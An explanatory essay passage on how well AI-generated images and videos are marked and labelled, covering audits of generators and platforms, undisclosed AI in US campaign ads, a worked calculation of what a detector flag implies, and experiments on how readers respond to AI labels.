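*Missing the Mark* (Rijsbosch, van Dijck and Kollnig, 2025) examined 50 widely used image generators. Only 19 (38%) had adequate machine-readable marking, and only 9 (18%) had adequate visible labels for deep fakes. The EU duty was more than a year from taking effect, so providers without adequate marking or labels weren't breaking it. The results show how many had acted without a legal duty, nearly two years after the White House commitments.

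The audit counted generators rather than images, so if the 19 generators included the most popular services, well over 38% of new AI images could have carried a mark. It was also done before the marking code and the December deadline, so a repeat in 2027 would test the law much better.

Platforms did badly in two tests from October 2025. In one, the Washington Post made a fake video with OpenAI's Sora, which attached C2PA metadata, and uploaded it to eight social platforms. Only YouTube disclosed anything about the video's origin, in a description that viewers had to click to see. One video is a tiny sample, but it was an easy case because the platforms only had to read the source from the metadata.

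The publication Indicator ran a larger test with 516 posts of AI-generated images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled about 30% of them, although all five had publicly promised to label such content. California's platform duty is supposed to close this gap in January. Article 50 of the EU's law has no equivalent duty.

Political campaigns also often fail to disclose their use of AI. Fortune reported in October 2026 that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had found 220 videos in the US midterm campaign that were made at least partly with AI. At least 155 of them, more than 70%, did not disclose it. The count covers only disclosure to viewers, so some of these videos may have carried hidden marks from the AI generator.

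Article 50 would not have required a label on all of these videos either. A campaign, as a professional user, would have to label a fake video of its opponent giving a speech. But an AI-made background of waving wheat is hardly a deep fake if nobody would take it for a particular place or event. The 70% figure is therefore a poor estimate of how many videos were deceptive, though it does suggest that campaigns rarely disclose AI use voluntarily.

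### What a flag tells the journalist, and what its absence tells her

Partial adoption of marking affects positive and negative test results very differently. Suppose a platform checks 1,000,000 images, of which 100,000 are AI-made, and 60% of the AI-made images carry a mark. Its detector finds 95% of the marks and wrongly flags 0.1% of unmarked images.

| | Number | Flagged | Not flagged |
|---|---|---|---|
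| AI-made, marked | 60,000 | 57,000 | 3,000 |
| AI-made, unmarked | 40,000 | 40 | 39,960 |
| Real | 900,000 | 900 | 899,100 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 57,940 | 942,060 |

Before the test, any image had a 10% chance of being AI-made. A flag is strong evidence that an image is AI-made, since 57,040 of the 57,940 flagged images are, or about 98%. The absence of a flag only cuts the chance roughly in half, to about 4.6%, since 42,960 of the 942,060 unflagged images are AI-made.

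A better detector would hardly help. If it found every mark, the chance for an unflagged image would fall only from 4.6% to 4.3%, because most of the missed images had no mark to find. More marking would help much more:

| Share of AI images that carry a mark | Chance that an unflagged image is AI-made |
|---|---|
| 38% | 6.6% |
| 60% | 4.6% |
| 95% | 1.1% |

The journalist's position is worse than the platform's, because she checks pictures that already look suspicious. If she thinks there is an even chance that the hospital picture is AI-made, finding no mark lowers that to about 30%, assuming the forger picked a generator without thinking about marks. If he deliberately chose one that adds none, her estimate should stay close to 50%.

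### What labels do to readers

A correct label is useful only if readers interpret it correctly. Altay and Gilardi (2024) showed news headlines to 4,976 people in the US and Britain. Participants rated headlines labelled as AI-generated as less accurate and were less willing to share them, whether the headlines were true or false and whether a human or an AI had written them. The effect was about a third as large as the effect of labelling a headline as false. Participants tended to assume that an AI had written the whole article without supervision.

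Wittenberg and colleagues (2025) tested labels on social media posts with 7,579 Americans and found that the labels also reduced belief in the posts and willingness to share them. The law's supporters want that effect on the hospital fake, but the label would have the same effect on an accurate evacuation diagram that the hospital had made with AI. Bontcheva and colleagues acknowledge this limit. Labels under the marking code are meant to inform people about the content's origin, not its trustworthiness, but readers apparently take them as a sign of both.

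Labels seem to have less effect on arguments than on factual claims. Gallegos and colleagues (2025) gave 1,601 Americans AI-written messages about policies such as letting colleges pay student athletes. They told some participants that an AI had written the message, told others that a human expert had, and told the rest nothing. The messages moved opinions by 9.74 percentage points on average. Nearly everyone who saw a label believed it, but the labels didn't significantly change how far opinions moved. This is less worrying than it may seem, since a good argument doesn't become worse because a machine wrote it, but it does mean that labels won't do much against mass-produced persuasion.

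Video can influence people even when they know it is fake. In three experiments by Clark and Lewandowsky (2026), with 175, 275 and 223 participants, people watched a deepfake of someone confessing to wrongdoing. Many who received a specific warning and believed it still relied on the video when judging the person's guilt. A visible label on a fabricated confession would therefore reduce the damage but not eliminate it.

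Labels might also make people trust unlabelled content too much. The best evidence comes from fact-checking labels, not AI labels. Pennycook and colleagues (2020) asked 1,568 people which headlines they would consider sharing. When no headlines had warnings, people would consider sharing 29.8% of the false ones. When the researchers stamped some of the false headlines "FALSE", this fell to 16.1% for those with the stamp but rose to 36.2% for those without it. An earlier experiment with 5,271 people found the same pattern in whether people believed the headlines.

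These numbers allow a rough calculation. If a platform stamps a share s of its false headlines and the two rates stay the same, people will share

16.1% × s + 36.2% × (1 − s)

of them overall. This is below 29.8% only if s is above about 32%. A platform that stamped 30% of false headlines, the share of AI posts that platforms labelled correctly in Indicator's test, would do no better than one that stamped none. At 60% the total would fall to about 24%.

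The comparison is loose because "FALSE" is a much stronger message than "AI", so both the benefit and the side effect may be smaller for AI labels. The side effect probably also changes with the share of content that is labelled. Still, the comparison gives a reason, unrelated to detectors, to care about how many fakes platforms label. If they label only a few, the labels may make the rest more believable.

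Pennycook and colleagues also found that stamping some of the true headlines "TRUE" removed the extra trust in unmarked false ones, presumably because readers no longer took a missing stamp to mean that someone had checked the headline. The nearest equivalent for pictures is a signature from the camera. From 2028, California will require makers of cameras and phones to offer users a way to record where a picture came from. If enough press photographs carry such a record, readers may become more careful with pictures that have none.
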